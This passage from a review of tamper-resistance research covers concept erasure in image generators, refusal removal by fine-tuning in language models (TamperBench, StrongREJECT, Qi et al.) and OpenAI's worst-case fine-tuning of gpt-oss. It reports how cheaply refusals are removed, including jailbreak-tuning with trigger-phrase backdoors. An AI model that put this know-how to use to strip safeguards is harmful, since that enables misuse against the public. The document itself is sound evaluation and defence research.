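For the main test, they fine-tuned all the weights of each edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 model for 200 steps on one of two small image sets. One set, from DreamBench++, showed people and artistic styles. The other, from DiffusionDB, contained images that users had made with Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images generated from prompts chosen to elicit it.

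| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| LCFDSD, first version | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| LCFDSD, second version | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

LCFDSD, an earlier defence from Pan, Gao and colleagues in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, is designed to separate the model's internal representations of clean and harmful images. Li, Gu and colleagues applied it to a model that ESD had already edited, and after fine-tuning, the combination did worse than ESD alone. However, they fine-tuned on ordinary pictures, while LCFDSD is meant to resist fine-tuning on harmful ones.

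ResAlign's erasure also survived adapter fine-tuning. After LoRA training on pictures of Pokémon, 0.3% of the ResAlign model's images contained nudity, compared with 32.7% for the original model after the same training. Both models learned the new subject about equally well. Applying ResAlign takes about an hour on one data-centre graphics card and slightly lowers general image quality.

Some of this success comes from a harsh erasure loss. In response to a sexual prompt, ResAlign may produce a distorted, mosaic-like picture instead of a harmless one. With ESD's gentler loss, ResAlign's rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% or 11.8% after LoRA training, depending on the dataset.

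### Meta-unlearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, observe that erasing nudity leaves related concepts such as skin in place, which makes nudity easier to relearn. Their method adds a second objective to the objective of an existing erasure method such as ESD or UCE. During training, it simulates fine-tuning on pictures of the erased concept and adjusts the released weights so that this fine-tuning would leave the model bad at drawing both the erased concept and the concepts it was supposed to keep.

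For a single simulated step of size τ, the added objective is approximately

−L_e + τ‖∇L_e‖² + τζ ∇L_e · ∇L_r

where L_e is the denoising loss on pictures of the erased concept, L_r is the loss on pictures to be kept, and ζ is a weight. Minimising the first term makes the model worse at the erased concept. Minimising the second shrinks the gradient on those pictures, so each step of relearning achieves less. The third term pushes the two gradients in opposing directions. A step that improves the erased concept should then make the harmless pictures worse, which Gao and colleagues call self-destruction.

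The evidence for self-destruction is limited. The researchers erased nudity with UCE plus the new objective, trained the model on nude images for 1 to 12 steps, and prompted it to draw a woman. After one step, the picture had no human features. Further training partly repaired the damage, and women reappeared, although the quality stayed fairly low. During erasure, the third term trended downward but fluctuated widely, and the researchers measured it in only one layer. Fine-tuning on harmless pictures for 100 steps did not trigger the damage.

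### SHACE

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own block of weights. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. When they fine-tuned models after erasing a concept, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to those of the original model than the outputs of other heads did. They infer that an edit stored in stable heads is easily undone. The erasure method SHACE therefore leaves those heads unchanged and makes the edit elsewhere.

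To find the stable heads, they fine-tuned the original model on five everyday subjects, including a dog and a backpack. They used DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, a personalisation method that updates a limited set of weights. At intervals, they compared each head's output with its output before fine-tuning. They summarised the output by its eight main directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, and calculated the overlap

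‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

where U₀ holds the original directions. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also measured the change in the output's average size, as |log(m/m₀)|. A head scores well if its overlap stays high and its size stays steady in every run, including the least favourable one. SHACE selects the 30 best heads in the cross-attention layers. It then erases the concept with a target like ESD's, supplemented by generated pictures of the concept, and sets the gradient to zero for the weights of those 30 heads.

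In their main experiment, Li, Xiong and colleagues erased the concept of guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. They tested each model with plain prompts that asked for a gun and with adversarial prompts, which a program had altered to get around the erasure. They counted an image as a success if a classifier found a gun in it. Adversarial prompts are the more sensitive test because they can reveal that a model is still able to generate guns even when plain prompts don't produce any.

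| Method | Plain prompts, before | Plain, after DreamBooth | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial, after LoRA | Adversarial, after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 60% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 42% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 40% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 16% |

Co-Erasing, which uses both text and pictures to define the concept, matched SHACE before fine-tuning but lost most of its advantage afterwards. ResAlign got worse under DreamBooth but not under LoRA, although it had started at 36%. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the tests used only about 50 prompts. At that size, SHACE's rise from 10% to 18% would be four more successes, and ESD's rise from 20% to 60% would be twenty. A second kind of adversarial prompt gave erratic results, with ESD's rate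 falling from 47% to 24% after DreamBooth.

A dog was also one of the subjects used to select the stable heads, which could have favoured SHACE. But fine-tuning on a person (18%) or a vase (20%) instead gave similar adversarial success rates, as did using two types of adapter not used in the selection (18% and 20%). Extending DreamBooth to 600 steps made little difference.

SHACE's lead was smaller on other concepts. For nudity, its adversarial success rate rose from 14% to 26% after LoRA fine-tuning, while ResAlign's rose from 38% to 40%. SHACE still produced less nudity, but the increase was smaller for ResAlign. For Van Gogh's style, SHACE's rate rose from 10% to 20% and ResAlign's from 16% to 22%.

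### Does it matter which heads SHACE protects?

Li, Xiong and colleagues repeated the gun experiment without protecting any heads, and again with 30 heads chosen in other ways.

| Protected heads | Plain prompts, before | Plain, after DreamBooth | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial, after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
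| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

Without protected heads, the erasure worked very well at release but broke down after fine-tuning. Protecting 30 heads prevented most of this loss, and the choice of heads made little difference. With plain prompts, protecting random heads or the least stable heads worked as well as protecting the most stable ones. With adversarial prompts, the success rate rose by 6 points when the most stable heads were protected, 8 points for random heads and 10 points for the least stable. The gaps between these groups amount to only one or two prompts.

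Protecting the least stable heads did not work badly, although the explanation behind SHACE implies that it should, because it pushes the edit into the stable ones. Choosing the stable heads clearly improved resistance to adversarial prompts, but most of the improvement was present before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore supports restricting which heads an erasure method may change, but gives only weak evidence that stability is the right criterion for choosing them.

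Adding the same protection to ESD also had mixed results. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the protection reduced the success rate from 24% to 10% for plain prompts, but only from 51% to 45% for adversarial prompts.

### Training on pictures of the erased concept

SHACE's experiments show resistance to incidental recovery, since the pictures used for fine-tuning show dogs, people and vases and do not teach a model to draw guns. Li, Xiong and colleagues state that neither SHACE nor other erasure methods that edit a model's parameters offer general guarantees against targeted relearning. They add that how much of an erased concept returns may depend on the data, training objective, adaptation method and length of training.

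Gao and colleagues tested targeted relearning by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using several methods, with and without meta-unlearning, and then fine-tuning the models on nude images from another generator. The table shows the share of test images that contained nudity, which was 97% for the original model.

| Erasure method | Before, without meta-unlearning | After 300 steps, without | Before, with meta-unlearning | After 300 steps, with |
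|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights | 6% | 56% | 0% | 33% |
| SDD | 1% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| UCE | 17% | 37% | 1% | 25% |
| RECE | 5% | 23% | 4% | 13% |

Meta-unlearning mostly delayed the recovery. Combined with ESD, it held the rate to 2% after 50 fine-tuning steps, compared with 32% for ESD alone, but by 200 steps the rates were 38% and 61%. An attacker could easily continue beyond 300 steps, since Liu and Zhang's longer DreamBooth runs took only minutes.

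The choice of erasure method mattered at least as much as meta-unlearning. RECE repeats UCE's calculation against new embeddings that still evoke the concept. Without meta-unlearning, it reached 23%, lower than any of the other methods reached with it.

Gao and colleagues also erased two cartoon characters and two painters' styles from the larger model SDXL. In their example pictures, meta-unlearning still suppresses these concepts after 100 steps of targeted relearning. Without success rates, it is hard to tell how typical the pictures are.

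Li, Gu and colleagues, who developed ResAlign, ran a milder version of this test by mixing sexual images into otherwise harmless fine-tuning data. When these images made up 20% or more of the data, most of the other methods produced nearly as much nudity as the original model. ResAlign produced much less at every proportion, although its rate also rose with the proportion. They consider perfect resilience to harmful data very difficult and perhaps impossible, because an attacker can teach the erased concept as if it were new, and pre-trained diffusion models are good at learning new concepts from a few pictures.

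### Re-tests by other researchers

All the re-tests of these three methods found so far come from developers of rival methods. Li, Gu and colleagues tested meta-unlearning by fine-tuning on harmless pictures. After training on DreamBench++, 11.3% of its images contained nudity, compared with 1.9% for ResAlign. After training on DiffusionDB, the figures were 15.2% and 6.9%. They attribute meta-unlearning's higher rates to its fixed training data and to a simplified gradient that ignores how a change in the starting weights affects the fine-tuned weights. The second explanation is doubtful because Gao and colleagues describe calculating the gradient through the simulated fine-tuning step.

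SHACE's developers had no reason to favor ResAlign, so their results are useful support for its durability against nudity. Plain prompts produced images counted as nudity 12% of the time before fine-tuning and 12% to 14% of the time after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion. These rates are much higher than the 0.1% that ResAlign's own developers measured at release, but the two tests used different prompts, and Li, Xiong and colleagues also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as failures.

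In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared a broader set of eleven erasure methods after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. They did not include ResAlign, meta-unlearning or SHACE, but their results provide a standard for judging those methods. They gave each method a robustness score, where higher is better. The published formula cannot produce some of the scores near 1, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values. After full fine-tuning, RECE ranked first with 0.98, followed by UCE with 0.94. ESD scored 0.68 and AdvUnlearn 0.16.

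AdvUnlearn did even worse with LoRA, scoring 0.09, the lowest of all eleven. It had done best in the Van Gogh test by Li, Liu and colleagues, where the text encoder stayed frozen. Alam and colleagues put adapters in both the text encoder and the denoising network. The two tests also used different concepts and data, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that AdvUnlearn's earlier success depended on where the adapter was.

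UCE's high score agrees with the finding by Suriyakumar and colleagues that training on unrelated pictures barely affects it. UCE also outscored ESD on Stable Diffusion 3 (0.85 against 0.56), even though that model has no separate cross-attention layers. Its resistance to incidental recovery may therefore carry over to newer models better than its design suggests.

RECE was not designed to survive fine-tuning, yet it came first in this comparison and relearned nudity more slowly than the other methods that Gao and colleagues tested. The main comparisons for the newer defences, ResAlign and SHACE, leave out RECE, so it is unclear how much either method improves on the best existing alternative.

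## Refusal training tested on 21 language models

Refusal training targets a model's responses rather than its knowledge. Two studies in October 2023 showed that undoing this training takes little data and money.

### Ten examples and one graphics card

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on small sets of harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The researchers then sent each model 330 different harmful requests, covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers received a 5, the most harmful rating.

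| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, the ten-example run took five training steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. With Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both.

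Qi and colleagues' main experiments updated all the weights of a small Llama model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, instead trained an adapter on Meta's largest chat model of the time. They rounded the frozen weights to 8 bits each, which reduced the 70 billion parameters to roughly 70 to 80 gigabytes, small enough for one graphics card. Renting the card and generating the training data cost under $200 in total. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the adapted one refused 5. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%, so this test detected no damage from the adapter.

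### StrongREJECT

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals partly by searching for stock phrases, a method that can count an empty answer as a successful attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found this problem throughout research on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. One earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

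Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests and a scoring method. A language model reads each request and answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on a scale of 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest possible ratings. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875.

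Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on the same scale. StrongREJECT's scores differed from the median human rating by 0.077 on average, while scores from a search for refusal phrases differed by 0.580. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later compared six automated scorers on two other sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time, second only to a newer method called JADES (92.3% and 95.2%).

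### How TamperBench works

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT to compare 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls them 21 of the most popular open-weight models, which overstates their popularity. Eight are Qwen3 models, six are Llama 3 and two are Mistral, and half of these 16 are base models without post-training. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which researchers had added defences.

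Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. Two use harmless text from books, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. Two do the same with harmful examples, and a fifth uses harmful examples translated into French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to every harmful training example so that the model learns to comply when a prompt contains it. The ninth, an embedding attack, adjusts the numerical form of the prompt instead of the model's weights.

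Badly chosen fine-tuning settings can make a fragile model look durable. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a program therefore ran 40 trials with different settings, including training lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps. It kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% of its original value. The embedding attack required too much compute for this search, so it ran with fixed settings.

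Qwen3-8B shows why the limit on MMLU-Pro matters. The original model scored 59%, so a tampered version must score at least 53%. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this limit and looked for the most harmful result of full fine-tuning, they got a model that scored 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, because each question has ten options. StrongREJECT can't be relied on to catch this loss of ability, because a wrong answer may still be detailed and persuasive.

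MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When they fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

### Every model gave way

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, with their general ability largely intact. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores from 0.86 to 0.90. The five defended models did little better, apart from one that had lost much of its general ability before any tampering.

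| Malicious fine-tuning | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives (a claimed legitimate purpose) | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor (a trigger phrase) | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with style modulation (a neutral framing) | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples in French | 0.76 |

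The most effective attack gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over plain fine-tuning is small. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is even smaller, so an attacker who can train only an adapter is almost as effective.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on two larger models, with 30 trials each and 64 harmful examples. After LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter versions had reached 0.81 and 0.83, apparently in the main experiment, which used 1,350 examples.

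The score also depends on answer quality, and larger models write better answers, so these figures don't necessarily mean that larger models have weaker refusals. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, yet the two refused about equally often after tampering (12% and 10%). The smaller model lost points mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

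### Accidental damage

Training on harmless book text also raised StrongREJECT scores, though by much less. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The 0.35 average overstates the harm that fine-tuning would typically cause by accident, because it comes from the most harmful eligible trial in each search. A company fine-tuning a model for its own purposes would train it once or a few times and would not choose settings to maximise harm.

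Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, using one fixed recipe for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and produced 138 new models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

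The type of data made a large difference. Each dataset had 21 LoRA runs across the seven main models. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. GSM8K, the mathematical word problems, weakened them in only three, all with the same model, and a set of medical exam questions in none. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training. After training on the three instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59% under LoRA and 53% to 84% under full fine-tuning.

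However, narrow training data does not reliably protect a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, whereas the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' GSM8K runs. Differences in the training recipe or the safety test might explain the conflict. RefusalGuard is also the defence that the paper proposes, and it looks more effective if the undefended model loses a lot of safety.

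Cao and colleagues also investigated whether fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests because they no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or because they still distinguish them but refuse less. They trained linear readouts on each original model's internal activations to separate the two kinds of request, then applied those readouts unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the distance between the average readings for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the readings.

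Every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, kept at least 97% of the original separation at the last token of the request. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the others.

This fits the wrapper hypothesis that Jain and colleagues tested on letter-counting models, except that here fine-tuning disrupts a safeguard that developers had added. The activations still contain the information that a request is harmful, but it has less effect on how the answer starts. The reduced effect is an inference, because a readout shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

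### Opposite effects of post-training in Llama 3 and Qwen3

In TamperBench, post-trained Qwen3 models ended up less harmful than base models after the same attacks, as we would expect if refusal training made models harder to tamper with. This was not the case for Llama 3. The table gives the average score after malicious tampering, assigned by a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores.

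| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

For Llama 3, the difference seems to come mostly from the quality of the answers. After tampering, the base and post-trained 8-billion-parameter models both refused 10% of the time, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Post-training had taught it to follow instructions, and it kept this skill after tampering. Base models tend to continue a prompt instead of answering it. In a manual check of ten responses from the untampered 1-billion-parameter base model, nine continued the prompt.

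Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of the time after tampering, compared with 9% for its base version, and its harmful answers were a little less specific and convincing. At 8 billion parameters the difference in refusals almost disappeared (11% and 10%). Hossain and colleagues don't know how Qwen's developers trained these models to be safe, so they can't trace the effect to a particular method.

Differences as small as 0.03 may not mean much. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with a different random seed, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. TamperBench's averages over several attacks should be steadier than single runs, but it includes only one model of each type at each size. Scores also depend on the scorer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 0.76 in the table but 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini applies the StrongREJECT rubric directly,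 as it did for the other TamperBench scores given here. The pattern in the two families is the same with both scorers, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute values.

### Compliance and real-world harm

A high StrongREJECT score shows that a model gives detailed, plausible answers to requests it should refuse, but not that those answers would help anyone do harm. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish the responses safely. Passing the MMLU-Pro rule doesn't show that the answers would be useful either. Changes in MMLU-Pro after tampering were not correlated with changes in LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, so a model that passes the rule may have become worse at the biology research tasks a dangerous user would need help with.

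Most of the models are small, which matters for the same reason. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers everything may contain little dangerous knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters and tested their biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. After removal, dangerous capabilities increased substantially with model size. TamperBench is therefore good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but it provides little evidence about how much harm follows.

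### Measuring throughout fine-tuning

TamperBench reports the highest score that each search found, and not how quickly a model got there. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model which holds out for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their test fine-tunes all of a model's weights for 500 steps and checks it at the start and after every 100. At step t, the model's score is

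S(t) × C(t)

where S is the share of questions about hazardous biology that it gets wrong and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two stops a model from scoring well by failing at everything. The final result, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must also have divided by the length of the run.

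Of the 11 models tested, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest at 0.358. Qwen3-1.7B came second with 0.334, ahead of Qwen3-4B with 0.284. But the integral depends on a model's starting point as well as its resistance. A model that never learned much biology has a high S from the first step, and fine-tuning that changes nothing still produces a positive score. Qwen3-1.7B may have scored higher than Qwen3-4B because it had less biology knowledge to begin with.

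The measurements are also coarse. Each check uses 100 questions per test, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Some of the temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed saw during fine-tuning could therefore be noise. Changing one training setting moved the result for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, which is larger than seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

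TamperTest measures hazardous knowledge, so it does not show how long refusals last. The same approach would work with StrongREJECT scores, but the checks would have to start well before step 100. After five steps, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to half of Qi and colleagues' requests. In Cao and colleagues' runs on harmless data, compliance rose 9 points by step 25 and 22 points by the end among the models that ended with weakened refusals.

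## Fine-tuning tests on Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss

TamperBench tested mainly small models. For a stronger model, testers need to find out both how cheaply its refusals can be removed and how much harm it could then help someone do. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, calls this help "uplift" and defines it as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides.

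### Removing the refusals

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to summaries of *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026), about ten hours and under $500 of computing power were enough to cut its refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its capabilities. Both results depend on the evaluators' choice of requests and capability tests, so they indicate the rough cost of the attack but cannot be compared with TamperBench's scores.

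Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it not to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. The paper gives no separate cost or number of steps for this stage. OpenAI had already used the same process to make non-refusing versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

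WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a public radio report from May, describes a process that used to take time and deep expertise but had become far more accessible and popular within months.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for maximum ability

Wallace and colleagues spent most of their effort on the second problem, which was how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone fine-tuned it specifically for biology or hacking. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this would cost $4.2 million, so the simulated attacker could spend roughly as much as the original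 training run cost.

For the biology version, the researchers continued reinforcement learning with the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on biology questions, browsing tasks and the unsafe prompts from the earlier stage. Early experiments had shown the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added training data for that skill.

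They then compared it with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
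| Free response: long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The study's summary, which places gpt-oss below o3, therefore fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

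The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote up procedures they had used in the laboratory and introduced errors that a model could not look up online. No model reached OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the free-response test, by contrast, the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero on that test because it refused to answer.

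Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Much of the ability was already in the model but hidden by refusals. An attacker with far less than a million dollars might get much of this improvement by removing refusals and connecting a browser, although part of it may come from training the model to use the browser.

The researchers also checked whether changes to gpt-oss's pre-training data had limited its biology ability. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not reduced the biology data in this way for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. With refusals removed from both models, they scored about the same on biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little. The researchers suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by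 training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they did not test this, and elsewhere they list restoring the filtered documents as a possible way to make the model more capable.

### Cybersecurity training added almost nothing

For the cybersecurity version, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve exploiting a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They tested it on harder, professional-level challenges excluded from the training data. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it was 3 percentage points below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

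The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so refusals can't explain the small gain. Most failures came from weak general skills. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such skills before release, so a little more training on hacking puzzles made hardly any difference. Supervised fine-tuning and changes to how the model chose its actions each added at most four points.

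Wallace and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker would gain by simply trying again. They modelled the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts as

100 × [1 − (1 − p)^m], with m = k^α

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for repeated attempts failing for the same reasons. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that each further attempt helps less. From the fitted curve, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker who is searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine may be able to afford that many. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

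### Why this does not measure durability

Wallace and colleagues assumed that the refusals would fail and measured what the model could do without them. Their conclusion does not depend on how many training steps it took to remove the refusals.

This also changes what a low score means. If a model does badly on hazardous biology after an attempt to undo unlearning, the unlearning may have held. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss no longer refused, so its failures on protocols and simulated networks show the limits of its ability. OpenAI's case for release rested on those limits, and a more capable model with the same refusal training would not have passed the same test.

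This kind of test can also underestimate what a model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The sets had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, for instance, and the researchers used fairly basic tools. The measured scores are therefore a lower bound for gpt-oss, and someone with better data or tools might get higher ones.

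### The release decision

OpenAI makes such decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could otherwise get. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, because at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

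OpenAI had a commercial interest in both conclusions. It could have stopped the fine-tuning too early, made the threshold for High too demanding or chosen convenient models for comparison. But it brought in three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. In response, the researchers added training data on protocol errors and built a new test with uncontaminated questions.

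But the reviewers did not repeat the fine-tuning. OpenAI says it asked them to examine its methods and results instead because repeating the work would have taken so many resources. METR (2025) could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

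METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, including which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores but not OpenAI's conclusion that they fall below High.

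The comparison with other open-weight models is easier to check, since anyone can download them. It was also somewhat unfavourable to OpenAI, because the researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors. However, the independent evidence is limited. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include, so the claim that other open-weight models had caught up depends on OpenAI's own follow-up tests.

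METR also points out that the simulated attacker had limited resources and that METR was not asked to consider anyone with more. OpenAI's study does not cover, for example, the possibility that a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the resulting model, which others could then fine-tune.

### Later models and official tests

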